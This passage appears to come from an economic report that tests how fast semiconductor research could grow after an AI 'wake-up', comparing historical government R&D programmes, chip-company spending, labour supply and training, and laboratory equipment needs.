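The most useful programmes to compare with chip research are those that already had large budgets. Kammen and Nemet include the defence build-up of the 1980s and the expansion of defence research after the attacks of September 2001, which both get little attention compared with Apollo. Both were closer in size to chip research than the defence research of the 1950s was, which Davidson found grew by 15% a year.

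The table below lists the programmes by starting level. Amounts are in 2002 prices and growth rates are continuous. From the energy research row down, starting levels are Kammen and Nemet's peaks minus their increases, and are assumed to be spending in the year before each programme began. Their figures don't include dates for the peaks, so the growth rates for energy and 1980s defence are rough. The shares of output for Apollo, energy and the Manhattan Project come from the Congressional Research Service, and the others are peak spending divided by US output at the time.

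| Programme | Starting level | Peak | Growth per year | From decision to peak | Peak share of US output | What ended the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | None | $10 billion | – | 2 years | 0.4% | Plants complete, then the end of the war |
| OSRD | $0.07 billion | $1.8 billion | 82% | 5 years | Under 0.1% | Level after the third year, then the end of the war |
| Energy research | $2.5 billion | $7.8 billion | 19% or more | Up to 7 years | 0.1% | Cheaper oil, less political support |
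| Space research | $4 billion | $23.8 billion | About 45% | 5 years | 0.4% (Apollo only) | Apollo past its most expensive stage |
| NIH | $15.1 billion | $28.4 billion | 10–11% | 5 years | 0.2% | Budget freeze |
| Defence research, 1980s | $30.8 billion | $58.4 billion | 7–13% | 4–8 years | 0.8% | Tighter defence budgets |
| Defence research after 2001 | $48.2 billion | $67.7 billion | 11% | At least 3 years | 0.6% | Still growing when the data end |

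Programmes that started below $5 billion grew at 19% a year or more, and programmes that started above $15 billion grew at no more than about 13%. With so few cases, the pattern could be partly chance. It could also reflect motives, since the fastest growth came when the country was at war or racing the Soviet Union. But smaller programmes would be expected to grow faster anyway, because the same increase in dollars is a larger percentage of a smaller budget. At their peaks, the space programme and the expansion of defence research after 2001 had each added about $20 billion to annual spending, which was a sixfold increase for the space programme and a 40% increase for defence research.

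Davidson's figure for semiconductor research in 2022, $80 billion, is roughly $50 billion in 2002 prices. The closest match in size is the defence research budget of 2001, which then grew at 11% a year. That growth had the support of a frightened public and a willing Congress, and it took place largely in a single country with a single customer.

### What carries over to chip research

Chip research may be able to grow faster than these programmes did. The US government alone paid for all of them, whereas semiconductor research already takes place in several countries, and governments and firms across the world could add money at the same time once they push hard on AI. The potential reward would also be larger, as Davidson argued.

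Chip research could also grow a lot before it took the share of output that governments have spent on past programmes. Apollo took 0.4% of US output at its peak, and the same share of world output would be about $400 billion a year. That is five times what was spent on semiconductor research in 2022, and spending that grew at 17% a year would take more than nine years to reach it. US defence research reached twice Apollo's share in the 1980s. Davidson's lower ceiling of 1% of world output is therefore only slightly above the share that one rich country has spent on one kind of research, although governments and firms across the world would have to match that effort.

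Most of the programmes ended because a war finished, oil got cheaper, or Congress turned to other priorities. There is little sign that a shortage of scientists held back growth in any of them except OSRD, and even there the evidence is indirect. Their peaks therefore don't show how far research could have expanded if the money had kept coming. After wake-up, funding might last longer, because better chips would make AI more profitable and give investors a reason to continue.

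There are stronger reasons, though, to think that the fast programmes make expansion look too easy. OSRD could draw on talent that no chip company will have. The government conscripted more than ten million men, and physicists who worked on radar were helping friends and relatives at the front. OSRD even had an office that dealt with draft deferments for its contractors' employees. It could also take scientists from peacetime research that everyone agreed could wait. A government that tried the same with chips would find most of the experienced researchers already working on them.

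Money could persuade leading chip firms to expand, but they would be less likely than OSRD's contractors to share people and equipment in the way that made OSRD quick. Several companies refused to sign contracts with OSRD's predecessor when it at first insisted on deciding who would own any resulting inventions. It had asked them to take their best people off their own projects, without profit, and perhaps see a competitor receive a licence to the results. After long negotiations, it let many contractors keep the first right to patent. Those companies were in one country preparing for war, and they had comparatively little to lose. Leading chip firms compete directly, some of them across rival states, and their manufacturing knowledge is worth far more to them than radar was to a radio company in 1940.

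Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who point out that Apollo and the Manhattan Project also served a single government buyer, and that neither needed large numbers of people and firms to adopt its technology. Neither had to make anything cheap, so the army could build several kinds of uranium plant and accept that some would be wasteful. Hardware research has to raise FLOP per dollar, so a chip that works but costs too much to manufacture is a failure. The need to keep costs down affects what research achieves more than how much of it is done, but it also means that chip companies have to test new methods at close to commercial scale, which requires more equipment for each researcher.

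Gross and Sampat warn against generalising from the war for a related reason: the US had a much less developed research system in 1940. OSRD first had to invent the research contract. A modern government already has funding agencies, national laboratories and standard contracts, so it could start spending sooner. But the lack of such institutions in 1940 also explains the low starting level, which made the percentage increases so large.

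No programme in the record combined wartime urgency with a budget as large as that of semiconductor research, so any estimate of how much urgency would add is a guess. The NIH doubling offers a rough guide, since a popular cause and a willing Congress tripled the budget's growth rate, from 3.4% to between 10% and 11%. If a hard push on AI also tripled the 4% growth rate of semiconductor research, the result would be 12%, close to the growth of the large defence budgets. Growth of 17% would require a bigger jump, and the field would have to sustain it for longer than any of the large programmes did. That could happen if the stakes were as high as Davidson supposes, but the government record alone suggests growth closer to 10 to 13%.

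## How fast chip research has grown under commercial demand

Companies, not governments, pay for most chip research, and they expand it when they expect to sell more chips. Records of their spending go back to the 1970s, and the AI boom that began in 2023 has given them an unusually strong reason to spend more on research.

### Four decades of company spending

Chip companies spent $64.6 billion on research in 2018, according to *Semiconductor R&D Spending Will Step Up After Slowing* (2019), an article from the market research firm IC Insights. Their spending had grown by 14.5% a year since 1978, which implies that they spent about $0.3 billion that year. US consumer prices rose by about 3.4% a year over the same period. Adjusted for this inflation, research spending grew at a continuous rate of about 10% a year.

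Most of this growth followed sales, which rose by 12% a year. The rest came from companies spending a larger share of their revenue on research. Given the two growth rates, that share must have more than doubled between 1978 and 2018.

Growth slowed sharply during the forty years covered by the average. The table below uses IC Insights' growth rates, except in the last row, which compares IC Insights' 2018 figure with the $80 billion Davidson used for 2022. Real growth is nominal growth minus the rise in US consumer prices.

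| Period | Nominal growth per year | Nominal growth, continuous | Real growth, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–2018 | 14.5% | 13.5% | 10% |
| 2008–13 | 3.3% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| 2013–18 | 3.6% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 2018–22 | 5.5% | 5.3% | 1.5% |

The figures imply that spending grew much faster before 2008 than after, at about 13% a year in real terms from 1978 to 2008, or almost 50-fold over thirty years. Davidson's model requires only 30-fold growth, but within twenty years and from a far higher starting level. The fast growth stopped in 2008, when chip companies were spending about $46 billion a year.

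In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimate much slower growth for the early decades, with research effort on chips rising about 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014, or roughly 7% a year. They exclude rises in pay, but that can explain only part of the difference. Explaining all of the gap between 10% and 7% would require skilled pay to have risen 3% a year faster than prices, more than tripling its purchasing power in forty years.

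The rest of the difference probably comes from which companies each source counts. IC Insights covers companies that design or manufacture chips, but leaves out equipment and materials suppliers, universities and government laboratories. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses a version of the economists' data that includes equipment. Large diversified companies such as AT&T also did important chip research in the 1970s, and a count that missed some of it would start too low and so overstate growth. The economists' 7% is therefore the better estimate of long-run growth in real inputs.

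The two approaches give closer estimates for the years just before the AI boom. Davidson's estimate of 4% a year covers 2000 to 2020, which includes some of the faster growth before 2008. Chip companies' real spending grew about 2% a year in the decade to 2018, although growth rose to around 4% in 2017 and 2018. The growth rate before wake-up was therefore probably between 2% and 5% a year.

Growth could have slowed because companies didn't want more research or because they couldn't find the people to do it. IC Insights mainly blames mergers. Chip companies agreed to more than 90 mergers and acquisitions after 2015, worth over $250 billion, and then cut overlapping jobs, facilities and research projects. Companies that were laying off researchers to raise profits had not run out of researchers to hire, which supports Davidson's view that research could grow faster if demand were stronger,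 though it doesn't show how much faster.

### Research spending during the AI boom

Nvidia has expanded its research faster than Davidson thought the whole field could. The table compares two recent periods with the same months a year earlier, using an Nvidia quarterly filing for 2025 and the results Nvidia (2026) published in August.

| Period | Research spending | Growth of research | Growth of revenue | Research as a share of revenue |
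|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months to October 2025 | $13.0 billion | 41% | 62% | 8.8%, down from 10.1% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $13.4 billion | 62% | 96% | 7.5%, down from 9.1% |

The growth doesn't seem to have slowed since. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's operating expenses, which are mostly research, were 57% higher than a year earlier. Davidson put the company's research budget at about $4 billion in 2021. By mid-2026, Nvidia was spending on research at a rate of $28 billion a year, which is growth of nearly 40% a year before adjusting for inflation.

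Some of this growth isn't in hardware research. Nvidia also develops AI models, robot software and driving systems, and its research budget presumably pays for some of the computing power this takes. Takeovers contribute a little. Without the acquisition costs that Nvidia books as research, the latest growth rate would be 59% rather than 62%. The company has also hired from competitors, which doesn't add people to the field. For example, in December 2025 it licensed technology from Groq, a smaller designer of AI chips, and hired Groq's founder and other staff.

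Other companies have expanded much less. Intel's annual reports show that its research spending rose 9%, from $15.2 billion in 2021 to $16.5 billion in 2024, while US consumer prices rose 16%. Intel still spent more on research than Nvidia in 2024, so the fall in its real spending offset part of Nvidia's growth.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses financial reports to track 60 of the world's largest research spenders, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Qualcomm, TSMC, Samsung and ASML. In June 2026, the OECD's *The case for timely business R&D data* reported that research spending by IT hardware and electronics companies grew by about 7% in 2025, after inflation. Spending by software and computer services companies grew by about 15%, and spending by the whole group grew by 6%, up from 3% in 2024.

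Nvidia had the fastest growth in the panel, at 43% before inflation, and Broadcom and AMD were also in the top five. Growth for hardware as a whole was only 7%, so judging the field by its fastest companies would be misleading.

The 7% figure is an imperfect measure of growth in chip research. Samsung, for example, makes phones and televisions as well as chips, so research on chips alone may have grown faster. The hardware group also leaves out the people who design AI processors at Alphabet and Amazon, which presumably count as software and services companies. On the other hand, the OECD corrects only for general inflation, not for faster rises in pay. It does remove the effect of takeovers, such as Broadcom's 2023 purchase of the software company VMware, which greatly increased Broadcom's research budget.

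The boom also took time to show up in research budgets. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025) shows that research by all American businesses grew 9.9% in 2022, 5.8% in 2023 and only 1.3% in 2024. The OECD thinks early AI research took place largely in start-ups, outside the budgets of the big companies it tracks. Growth in 2025 and 2026 is therefore better evidence about the boom than an average since 2021.

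### Why purchases grew faster than research

Spending on data centres has grown far faster. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year. By the end of October, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their plans at $720 billion to $740 billion, 76 to 80% more than in 2025. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) reports that they spent $497 billion in the first nine months of the year, 93% more than in the same months of 2025.

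Davidson expected worldwide spending on computation to grow by about 22% a year after wake-up. Data-centre spending has grown several times faster than that, while hardware research has grown less than half as fast as he expected. The two spending figures aren't directly comparable, because Davidson meant growth in the number of chips, without price rises. His estimate also covers every kind of chip, and production of AI chips can grow faster than the total by using capacity that had been making other chips.

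Research can grow more slowly than a chip company's revenue, partly because a chip costs roughly the same to design whether the company sells one million or two million. Nvidia's research budget grew by more than 60% in the year to mid-2026, but its revenue roughly doubled, so research took a smaller share of revenue than before.

Much data-centre spending does not fund chip research. Some of it pays for construction, power supplies, cooling and networks. Nvidia keeps about 75% of what buyers spend on its chips as gross profit, which is what remains after production costs. In the quarter to July 2026, it spent $7.1 billion on research and returned $26 billion to its shareholders.

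Nvidia's purchase commitments are the clearest sign that the boom favours production. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the company's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months. The latest increase came mainly from agreements to buy memory chips over several years. The immediate purpose of these agreements is to secure supplies, and memory makers can meet them largely by building more factories for products they already know how to make. The agreements could also encourage memory makers to do more research, because they make future revenue more certain.

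A company that needs computing power next year has to buy chips that already exist or are close to production. Research started today would help with purchases several years from now, when the company might have different needs or less money. If sales stay this high, research will probably follow eventually, since chip companies' research grew slightly faster than their sales over the forty years to 2018.

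Davidson's argument about demand has a gap, because no single company would receive all the benefit of better chips. By his logic, the four companies' purchases in 2026 would justify spending about $365 billion on research that doubled FLOP per dollar, more than four times what the whole chip industry spent on research in 2022. But any one company may have no reason to spend that much, even if the total benefit is that large. If Amazon paid for a better manufacturing process at TSMC, its competitors could buy chips made with the same process. Nvidia could charge more for better chips, but it already sells its current ones at very high margins.

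### State support for chip research

A government could fill this gap, because it can pay for research that benefits many companies at once. The United States and China have both spent heavily on chips, but mostly on production.

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to support chip manufacturing and $11 billion for research over five years. The research funding is about $2.2 billion a year, less than 3% of what the industry spent in 2022. It could raise the level of research once, but would not keep it growing. Much of the research funding was supposed to go through Natcast, a non-profit set up to run a national research centre. In August 2025 the Department of Commerce took back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, which disrupted the programme meant to spend the money but did not abolish the funding.

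China supports its chip industry mainly through national investment funds, known together as the Big Fund. The first raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, the second about 204 billion in 2019, and the third 344 billion, or about $47 billion, in 2024. The funds buy stakes in chip companies, and much of the money has gone into factories. If a fifth of the third fund went to research over five years, it would add about $2 billion a year, close to the American figure.

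China is also trying to develop its own chip-making equipment because US export controls prevent it from buying the most advanced foreign machines. This has probably increased research by more than the funds alone would, since Chinese equipment companies also spend their own revenue on it. But much of the work reproduces machines that companies such as ASML already sell. It counts as a research input, but until Chinese companies catch up, it will raise FLOP per dollar at the frontier less than the same amount of original research would.

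Neither government has come close to a crash programme for chip research. Nvidia's growth over half a year added $5.1 billion to research spending, more than the two governments' programmes would add in a year on these assumptions. Governments are therefore the clearest example of powerful actors that have not yet expanded chip research as fast as they could.

### Between the two rates

The companies that buy computing power already behave much as Davidson expected after wake-up. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares in 2026, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together had $36 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, they spent $45 billion more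 than their operations brought in. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that large data-centre operators could invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027.

Nvidia gave its shareholders more than three times its research budget in the first half of its financial year, so it was not trying to expand research at any cost. It may have been unable to hire and equip more researchers usefully, in which case its research is already growing about as fast as it can. Or it may see little need to hurry while customers buy everything it can produce. The second explanation is probably at least part of the reason, and it means that research could grow faster if competitors or governments gave Nvidia a reason to push harder.

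As a rough estimate, suppose chip companies were spending $100 billion a year on research in 2025, which allows for some growth since Davidson's figure of $80 billion for 2022. Nvidia's additional $5.1 billion over six months would then raise the total by about 10%, even if every other company's spending stayed the same. The table shows the result for different growth rates at the other companies, assuming 3% inflation.

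| Nominal growth at other companies | Nominal growth of the field | Real growth of the field, continuous |
|---|---|---|
| –5% | 6% | 3% |
| 0% | 10% | 7% |
| 5% | 14% | 10% |
| 10% | 19% | 14% |
| 14% | 22% | 17% |

The other companies would therefore have to raise their research budgets by about 14% a year for the field to reach Davidson's 17%. This is more plausible than it would have been in the 2010s, when growth of 3 or 4% was normal. But the OECD's figure of 7% real growth for hardware in 2025 includes Nvidia, so the other companies' budgets probably grew by well under 10% before adjusting for inflation. If they grew by 5 to 7% in 2026, the whole field's real spending grew by 10 to 12%.

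Real research inputs must have grown more slowly than that. Part of the money went into higher pay for chip engineers, and part of Nvidia's budget went into AI models and software. Staff numbers also tend to lag behind a company's finances. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, TSMC's workforce grew by 8% a year from 2009 to 2020, while its revenue grew by 14% a year from 2011 to 2021. A reasonable estimate is that people and equipment across the field are growing by 7 to 10% a year in 2026, about twice the rate before the boom but about half of Davidson's 17%.

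Research on AI chips alone has grown faster. Nvidia's research spending grew by around 35% a year after inflation between 2021 and 2026, which matches the top of Davidson's range. Such a narrow field can grow quickly by recruiting engineers who used to design phone or computer chips. Anyone who expects most progress over the next few years to come from better AI chip designs rather than new manufacturing processes has good reason to use a rate above 17%.

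Even the slower growth of the whole field may not last. During the internet boom, from 1996 to 2000, real research spending by American businesses grew about 8% a year, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. Over the next four years, it hardly grew. Investors were already nervous in the autumn of 2026, when the four largest data-centre operators lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their quarterly results. Davidson's model needs fast growth to continue for up to twenty years, and so far the AI boom has produced about two years of faster growth in hardware research.

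## How fast skilled researchers can be added

Most research money pays salaries, so the effect of a larger budget depends on how much of it goes to hiring more researchers rather than raising the pay of existing ones.

### How the money divides between pay and people

The division depends on the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when their pay rises by 1%. The wage bill is the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay, so with continuous growth rates:

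growth of wage bill = growth of labour + growth of pay

If the elasticity is e, pay has to grow 1/e times as fast as labour. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

growth of labour = growth of wage bill × e / (1 + e)

The table applies the formula to a wage bill growing 30% a year, then works backwards from the 17% growth in labour that Davidson's estimate requires. Pay is adjusted for inflation.

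| Elasticity | Labour growth if the wage bill grows 30% | Wage-bill growth needed for 17% labour growth | Pay after five years of 17% labour growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 51% | 5.5 times the starting level |
| 1 | 15% | 34% | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 20% | 26% | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 22.5% | 23% | 1.3 times |

An additional researcher costs more than her salary, because the higher pay that attracts her also goes to everyone who would have stayed without it. At an elasticity of 1, hiring 1% more people means paying everyone 1% more, so the wage bill rises by 2% and each new researcher effectively costs two salaries, or three at an elasticity of 0.5. Employers can try to offer the higher pay only to newcomers, but their existing staff can then get it by changing jobs.

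In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) looked for this effect in wage data from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. He found that federal research spending significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially physicists, aeronautical engineers and others in defence-related work. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a commentary on his study, notes that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers had no such pay rises.

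This contrast makes it more likely that federal money caused the rises, since a general boom in engineering would have raised pay in all of these occupations. It also suggests that engineers don't move between specialities very easily. If many chemical engineers could have switched to aeronautics, pay in the two fields should have evened out.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. Taken literally, this means that roughly 70% of additional spending buys more research and the rest goes into higher pay. If a budget grows by 10%, research grows by 7%, and salaries are 60% of costs, pay must have risen by 5%. The elasticity of research with respect to pay is then 7 divided by 5, or 1.4. The same calculation across Goolsbee's range gives elasticities of about 1.2 to 2.

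The doubling of the NIH budget suggests a smaller effect on pay, since biomedical research prices rose only about 6% more than consumer prices over those five years. But NIH caps the salaries its grants can pay, which may have held the price index down, so Goolsbee's range seems a reasonable guide. It implies that if real spending on chip research is growing by 10 to 12% a year, the number of people and amount of equipment are growing by about 7 to 9%, close to the 7 to 10% estimated above for 2026.

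The elasticity is low in the first months after wake-up because employers can mostly just outbid each other for the same people. It rises as people retrain and students graduate.

### Longer hours, later retirement and immigration

Employers can almost immediately get more work from the researchers they already have. A team that goes from 45 to 50 hours a week supplies 11% more labour, which is as much as the field would add in about seven months if it grew 17% a year. But a team can do this only once, and the extra hours are likely to be less productive than the rest.

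Employers can also persuade people to stay. If 5% of researchers normally leave the field each year and better pay cuts this to 3%, the workforce grows two percentage points faster. Better pay also keeps the most experienced people, who are the hardest to replace.

Immigration can bring qualified people to a country within months, depending on how long a visa takes. But Davidson estimated research inputs for the whole world, and immigration adds to that total only if those people would otherwise have worked outside chip research or lacked the equipment to do it well.

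Governments have also made such moves harder. In September 2025 the United States imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new applications for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled workers from abroad. Since 2022 it has restricted Americans from helping Chinese companies develop or make advanced chips. Taiwan told recruiters in 2021 to stop advertising jobs in China. After wake-up, rival governments that wanted more chip research at home would have even stronger reasons to keep their engineers from leaving.

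### Training: the postwar surge in physics

Students close to finishing a degree in physics or electrical engineering can join the field within a year or two if chip companies offer them better jobs than other employers do. Training additional people takes longer, because a first degree usually takes three or four years, and an American doctorate in physics took about five more in the 1950s.

The best evidence that a country can train researchers quickly comes from American physics after the Second World War. Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, finds that the number of new US physics doctorates per year doubled every 13 years on average between 1890 and 1941, but every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951. By the mid-1950s, US universities were awarding as many physics doctorates every two years as they had from 1861 to 1929.

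Government policy caused much of this growth. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Kaiser points out that the share of Americans in their late twenties, the usual age for doctoral students, was falling while the number of physics doctorates rose. But after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the number of physics doctorates in Britain grew no faster than doctorates in general, and in Canada it grew more slowly.

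The 41% is growth in the number of new doctorates per year, and the number of people working in a field grows much more slowly. According to Kaiser, the number of American scientists and engineers with doctorates rose from 45,000 in 1950 to 106,000 in 1963, or 6.6% a year. Physics grew faster than any other science, but even in the Soviet Union, which also expanded physics faster than any other field, Kaiser puts the growth rate of new physicists entering the labour force at 10.7% a year from 1951 to 1974. Davidson's 17% refers to the whole research effort, so the right comparison is with these lower rates.

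Most of the growth in the first years of the surge must have come from people who were already partly trained, because someone who started a five-year doctorate in 1945 would not have finished until 1950. Many were probably veterans returning to studies the war had interrupted. Chip research would have no such backlog of students after wake-up.

On the other hand, American physics expanded this fast while drawing on only part of the population. Women earned about a sixth of physics bachelor's degrees in the 1930s, but only 4% after the war. A country that recruited more widely could probably have trained more physicists, or better ones.

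The surge ended with too few jobs for the people trained during it. According to a history of the period by Optica, the optics society, nearly 1,000 applicants competed for 253 advertised jobs at a physics conference in 1968. Two years later, 1,010 people competed for 63. The number of new doctorates then fell from about 1,600 a year to about 1,000 by the end of the 1970s.

### Moving researchers from other fields

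Because training takes so long, many of the extra researchers in the first five years would have to come from other fields. Davidson saw the surge of papers about Covid-19 in early 2020 as an encouraging sign that researchers can switch fields quickly.

The almost hundredfold rise greatly overstates the growth in useful work, partly because the count started close to zero and partly because a paper counts the same whether its author worked on it for a year or for two weeks. A cardiologist who wrote up data on Covid patients and then went back to her usual research added a paper and an author to the count but very little labour. Many Covid papers needed only patient records, a computer or skills the authors already had, whereas someone new to chip manufacturing research needs scarce equipment and a lot of practical knowledge that companies keep secret.

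Machine learning is a more useful comparison, because its growth lasted for years. The *Takeoff speeds report* cites estimates, based on the number of people publishing, that research effort grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in graphs between 2012 and 2020. Davidson thought the true rates were lower, partly because many of the new authors were young and not all worked full-time on research. Even so, the estimates show that a technical field can attract people faster than 17% a year when the work is exciting and well paid. But newcomers could learn machine learning from public papers and free software, and chip manufacturing is much harder to learn that way.

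Scientists usually need a strong reason to change topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied this using NIH grant competitions, each reserved for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children and offering about $2 million to $3 million. Myers measured how closely each scientist's earlier publications matched the topic, then used scientists' decisions about whether to apply to estimate how much money would compensate them for changing topics.

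Scientists' decisions to apply for grants depended much more on how similar the topic was to their past work than on the money offered. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity raised a scientist's chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimates that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, a common amount of change in his data. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the study, which estimated that even a fairly small change would require an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding.

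It would be too pessimistic to assume that each new chip researcher costs $4 million to attract. At that rate, the $15 billion that 17% growth would have added to semiconductor research in its first year would attract fewer than 4,000 people. But the $4 million is a research grant, so it also pays for staff and experiments. And Myers studied academics, who choose their own topics and can ignore a competition that doesn't interest them, while a chip company can hire a physicist and tell her what to work on. According to the published version of the study, directing research may be worth the extra cost, because more productive scientists apply for these grants.

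Myers also compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of NIH's budget limits. Winners published more than losers, and their work moved closer to the topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. Attracting people to chip research may therefore require paying them well for as long as they are needed, especially if they can easily return to their old field.

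People who do move may be less productive at first. Hill and colleagues call this the pivot penalty in a 2025 *Nature* study. They measured how far researchers had moved by comparing the journals each paper cited with the journals its authors had cited before. About 7.4% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with about 2.2% of the papers furthest from it. They found the same pattern in patents and in research on Covid-19.

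This doesn't mean that a newcomer does only 30% as much useful work. An unfamiliar author may get fewer citations for equally good research, and some people change fields because their work was going badly. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of the study, says the study doesn't sufficiently explore the benefits of changing fields, and questions measuring distance by journals rather than fields. Still, the penalty is large and appears in many kinds of research, so it probably applies to chip research too.

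Changing fields seems to set researchers back less when they do it early in their careers. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university, of which 38.5% came from people changing subject. Among students who enrolled, an average-sized change of subject lowered the rate of graduation at any given time by 10.7% (plausible range 1% to 19%). Students who had changed subject published about as much as the others and were cited about as often. This comparison includes only admitted students, who may have been unusually well suited to the change, but it suggests that chip companies would do better to recruit young physicists and materials scientists than established professors.

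If new researchers are less productive only until they gain experience, their inexperience mainly delays growth in useful labour. Suppose they are half as productive as experienced researchers for their first two years. In a field that loses 5% of its researchers a year and grows by 4% a year, people in their first two years make up about 16% of the total. If growth rises to 17%, they make up about 36%, which reduces the average researcher's output by about 10%. Their share then stays constant, so useful labour grows by 17% a year, but the field remains about eight months behind where it would have been if average output hadn't fallen. The delay would be longer if experienced researchers had to spend much of their time teaching.

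### The workforce that chip companies already struggle to find

Chip companies expect shortages at growth rates far below 17%. In 2023 the US trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, forecast that the country's chip workforce would grow from 345,000 to 460,000 by 2030, or about 4% a year. It expected 67,000 of the 115,000 new jobs to go unfilled if Americans kept completing the necessary degrees at the same rate. South Korea's trade body forecast that the country would need 304,000 chip workers by 2031, up from 177,000 in 2021, or growth of 5.4% a year, and would be more than 50,000 short.

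These forecasts cover factory technicians as well as researchers, and they come from organisations that want governments to pay for training. They also estimate the shortage if pay and students' choices stayed the same, but both would change after wake-up. Such forecasts can be wrong. In 1964, American experts predicted a shortage of physicists around 1970, but there turned out to be too few jobs for physicists.

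Employers have already begun sharing the profits of the AI boom with their staff. In September 2025 SK Hynix, the South Korean company that supplies much of the memory for AI chips, agreed to pay employees a tenth of its operating profit as bonuses and removed the previous cap. The bonuses may help it keep its engineers and attract others from Samsung, but they add few people to the field unless they also draw workers from other industries or lead more students to study engineering.

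The Dutch government has tried to increase the supply of skilled workers directly. In 2024 it announced a €2.5 billion package for the region around Eindhoven, where ASML is based, which included money for technical education, housing and transport. Even when enough engineers are trained, a shortage of homes within reach of ASML can limit how many it can hire.

### Whether enough people exist

Davidson's claim that enough skilled people exist relies on people from finance, physics and materials science, who would not all be equally helpful. Materials scientists and many physicists already understand the films, plasmas and optics used in chip manufacturing. People in finance have strong mathematical and programming skills that help with chip design software and simulations but are less useful for fixing a manufacturing process that produces too many faulty chips. Electrical engineers and programmers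 elsewhere in the technology industry are probably the largest source of chip designers.

As a rough estimate, a field of 100 researchers growing 17% a year for five years would reach the equivalent of 234. The table lists generous but not extreme assumptions about how many of the extra 134 could come from outside the field.

| Source | Assumption | Added after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the old rate | 4% a year | 22 |
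| Fewer departures | 3% leave each year instead of 5% | 13 |
| Fewer departures | 3% leave each year instead of 5% | 13 |
| Longer hours | 10% more useful work per person | 17 |
| Experienced people from other fields | Whatever is still missing | 45 |

If newcomers are less productive at first, as assumed above, the last figure rises from 45 to about 70. By Davidson's figures, all other computing and electronics research was about four times as large as semiconductor research. If the missing researchers came only from there and cost the same to employ, chip companies would need to attract roughly 11 to 18% of that field's researchers over five years. That is a lot, but physics and materials science could supply some of them. Davidson's claim is therefore plausible for the first five years.

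To attract these researchers, real pay in chip research would have to be 1.5 to 2 times as high after five years, using elasticities from Goolsbee's range. Such salaries might draw people away from software or finance, and governments and large firms that expected trillions of dollars from AI could afford them. But the wage bill would have to grow by 26 to 31% a year, rather than 17%, because so much of the extra money would go into raising pay instead of adding researchers.

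The claim is much weaker for the following five years. After ten years of 17% annual growth, yearly spending on semiconductor research alone would have risen by $360 billion, even with pay held at its original level. That increase is more than was spent on all other computing and electronics research when Davidson wrote. Chip companies would already have hired the most suitable and willing people. Those still in other fields would be less suited to chip research and harder to persuade, and their employers would be offering more to keep them.

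After the first five years, growth in the number of human researchers would depend mostly on training. Students who started doctorates in response to wake-up would begin to finish around then, as the supply of experienced outsiders ran low. But the determined expansions of the Cold War increased scientific workforces by roughly 7 to 11% a year over long periods, so growth in that range is more realistic than 17%.

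## How fast laboratories, tools and pilot factories can be added

New researchers also need equipment. A company might hire a physicist within a few months, but if she then has to wait two years for a laboratory, she adds little in the meantime. How much the delay matters depends on the kind of chip research she does.

### What different kinds of research need

Chip designers mostly need computers. They describe a circuit in software, simulate it, and pay a manufacturer to make some test chips before ordering large numbers. A company can buy or rent conventional computers fairly quickly, although after wake-up it would have to compete for them with AI developers. Designers can start before a manufacturing process is ready. The Belgian research centre imec, for example, publishes design kits for future generations of chips, and in October 2025 it added memory circuits to one of these kits.

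Process and materials research needs much more. Engineers work in clean rooms, where filtered air keeps dust off the circuits. They print patterns with lithography scanners, add and remove thin layers of material with other machines, and measure the results with instruments that can detect errors of a few nanometres. They also use up silicon test wafers. Because a change at one step can spoil a later one, they eventually have to try the whole sequence on a pilot line, a small but complete factory for experiments. A single missing machine can hold up the entire line.

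The share of research costs that goes on equipment is hard to measure, because companies tend to report spending on laboratories and factories together. ASML's accounts give a rough upper limit for one company. In 2025 it spent €4.7 billion on research and €1.6 billion on property, plant and equipment, according to *Financial performance*, part of its annual report for that year. Even if the whole €1.6 billion had gone to laboratories, it would equal only about a third of the research budget. The equivalent figure for 2024 is almost half.

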